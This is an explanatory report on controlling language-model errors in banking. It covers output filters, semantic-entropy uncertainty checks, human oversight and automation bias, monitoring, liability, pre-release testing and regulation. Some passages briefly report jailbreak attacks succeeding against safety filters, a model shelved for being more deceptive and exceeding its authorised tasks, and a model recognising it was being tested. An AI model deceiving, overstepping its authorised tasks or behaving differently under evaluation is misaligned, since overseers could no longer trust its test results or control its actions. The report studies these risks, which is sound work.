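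A filter is a second program that examines a prompt or an answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to stop users from extracting instructions for making weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial attacks, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The filters increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest soon afterwards, four participants got past the filters on all eight questions. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that an improved version wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

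When errors are rare, even an accurate filter can give staff mostly false alarms to review. Suppose 50 of the bank's 10,000 letters contain an invented offer, and a filter catches 90% of those but flags 2% of the good letters. It stops 45 bad letters, lets 5 through and flags 199 good ones. More than four in five of its alarms are false, so the staff who review them may start approving letters without reading them closely.

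A simple program is better for some errors. It could look up every repayment scheme named in a letter and block the letter if any of them isn't on the bank's list. Anyone can understand why this check blocked a letter, even though nobody can explain why the model wrote it. The check would miss an offer described without naming a scheme.

A system can also pass uncertain cases to a person. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose guidance Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, recommends this when a system can't provide enough confidence in unexpected conditions. The difficulty is knowing when a language model is uncertain. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. They then calculate how widely the answers are spread:

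H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If the bank's model reads an applicant's income as £30,000 nine times out of ten and £36,000 once, H is about 0.33. If the ten answers split five, three and two among three different incomes, H is about 1.03, and the system could send the file to a loan officer.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, which is useful but far from perfect. It requires several runs for each question and can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, such as misreading a bonus as monthly income. Repeatability tests also miss such mistakes, so a bank that uses both checks would still not detect them.

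### Putting a person in charge

Rules for AI often require human oversight. Morrison Foerster explains two forms in the OCC's framework. A human in the loop approves each output before anyone uses it. A human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

The main weakness of both is automation bias, or over-reliance on the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

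| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Training people about AI doesn't seem to be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT while they diagnosed written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Those who received only correct advice scored 84.9%, and those who received wrong advice in half of the cases scored 73.3%. Other experiments have found that adding an explanation often doesn't help people reject bad advice.

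Workload makes the problem worse. If a loan officer needs three minutes to check a letter against the file, checking 200 letters takes ten hours. If 1% of the letters are wrong, she will find about two mistakes in that time, so she has little reason to expect one in the next letter. Her manager will probably also expect her to go faster, because otherwise the model saves little time.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make matters worse, because they make a faulty algorithm seem safe and let the agency or developer blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green wants agencies to show first that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works in experiments.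 He wants the public to be able to review this evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm.

Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that benefits from the algorithm, but the experiments it requires cost money and may not reflect a normal working day. A bank could get more realistic evidence by regularly adding letters with known mistakes to the loan officers' queue. If the officers catch only 6 of 20, the bank knows their approval is a weak safeguard and can give them more time or send fewer letters. The bank would have to remove the planted letters before they reached customers.

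Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, also consider human oversight of individual outputs inadequate, Alexander (2026) reported in May in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They would rather see firms make someone responsible for the whole process. In February, members of a Bank of England consortium had discussed how keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt AI agents (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and having a person approve each one would slow it to human speed.

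Making an executive responsible for the process gives someone with a budget a reason to pay for testing and the authority to stop the system, but it does not by itself catch a bad letter. The bank still needs staff to review individual cases when customers complain, because the executive won't know the details and a dissatisfied customer needs a person to negotiate with.

### Watching the model after launch

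A bank can't check every output, but it can check a random sample. Suppose the model normally makes an error in 2% of summaries, and staff check 200 summaries a week. They would expect about 4 errors. A common rule is to investigate when the error rate exceeds:

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 200, the limit is just under 5%, so 10 errors would trigger an investigation. Chance alone would produce that many errors in fewer than 1% of normal weeks. If the true error rate rose to 5%, the sample would reach 10 errors in slightly more than half of weeks, so the bank would probably notice within a fortnight. The sample would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one customer in 10,000. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework covers monitoring of rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. Complaints may be a better source than random samples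 for finding such events.

Monitoring can show that a model should be switched off because conditions have changed. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the sepsis model it was using because it produced too many false alerts (Finlayson et al., 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). The pandemic had changed which patients came to the hospital. Staff could recognise the problem without knowing how the model calculated its scores.

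### Who pays for a mistake?

Liability gives an organisation a reason to use the other controls. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812. He only had to show what the chatbot had told him and that he had reasonably relied on it. By the same reasoning, a bank might have to compensate a customer if its model offered them a repayment holiday that did not exist.

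Few people would go to a tribunal over such a small sum. Liability also works poorly if the injured person never learns that an AI made a mistake. For example, a refused applicant can't easily find out that the model left a second job out of her summary.

Within the supply chain, the deployer may bear most of the cost of a model's errors. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, says that AI suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. A bank that pays $20,000 a month could recover at most $240,000, even if the model's errors cost it $5 million. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. These terms give the bank a strong reason to be careful, but they weaken the incentive for the supplier, which is often the only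 company able to fix the model.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts more of the burden on producers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume that a product was defective if this is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. A producer can therefore lose a case because its model is too complex for the claimant to explain. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, so it could help a patient harmed by a medical chatbot but not an applicant wrongly refused a loan.

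### Tests before release

Developers can refuse to release a model that does badly in tests, even if they can't explain its behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

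The case shows that such tests can delay a commercially important product. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself, and another company could set a lower standard. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite that model's lower monitorability. Test results can also be too favourable if the model recognises that it is being tested, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

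The bank still needs tests of its own. It could decide in advance to launch its summarising tool only if the tool omits a debt from fewer than 1% of files. To be 95% confident of this, it would need to test the tool on about 300 files that contain debts and find no omissions, by the same 3/n rule as for harms in a trial. If it found one omission, it would need about 475 files. Setting the standard in advance makes it harder for managers to lower it once they have spent money on the project.

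### What bank regulators expect

US regulators have set no specific requirements for how banks control language models. Their April 2026 guidance excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing fast, not because regulators found it unexplainable. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, also defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". This definition would have suited language models poorly even without the exclusion, because a letter to a customer is not a quantitative estimate in the way a credit score is.

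The guidance still tells banks to use their own risk management to determine the controls for tools it doesn't cover, as noted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by a company that sells AI controls. The American Banker article supports dropping rules that did not fit language models but criticizes the agencies for not replacing them. It predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor these systems. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

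The agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI, but it had not appeared by early December. The OCC's framework for examiners has filled part of the gap since November, but it sets no requirements for banks. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella organisation published it in September, with questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners.

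| Place | Main document | Does it cover language models? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Interagency guidance, April 2026 | No | In use, but not enforceable |
| United States | OCC framework for examiners, November 2026 | Yes | In use, but sets no requirements for banks |
| United Kingdom | Principles for model risk management, 2023 | Not specifically | In force since May 2024 |
| Singapore | AI guidelines, October 2026 | Yes | Phased in from October 2027 |
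| Canada | Guideline E-23, September 2025 | Yes | Takes effect in May 2027 |

In Britain, members of the Bank of England's consortium discussed how the existing principles apply to generative models, prompts and document retrieval components, according to its February minutes. The Financial Conduct Authority has added examples of good and poor practice, partly from trials in which firms test AI under its supervision (FCA, *AI in financial services*, 2026). Internationally, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) consulted in June on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

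Canada takes a different approach from the United States. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), applies to banks and insurers, and its definition of a model includes AI methods, with no exception for generative AI. The guideline would therefore cover both the bank's scoring model and its language model. OSFI wants firms to give each model a risk rating and apply stricter controls to riskier ones.

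This keeps language models within the rules, but it could create a problem that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues noticed in similar guidelines. A model that nobody can explain tends to get a higher risk rating, which then increases the demand for an explanation. The 2023 draft of E-23 expected validators to ensure that the relevant people could understand the model. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) wrote in July that firms had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. No bank can fully do this for a large language model, so the guideline's effect will depend on whether OSFI accepts tests, limits and monitoring where an explanation is missing.
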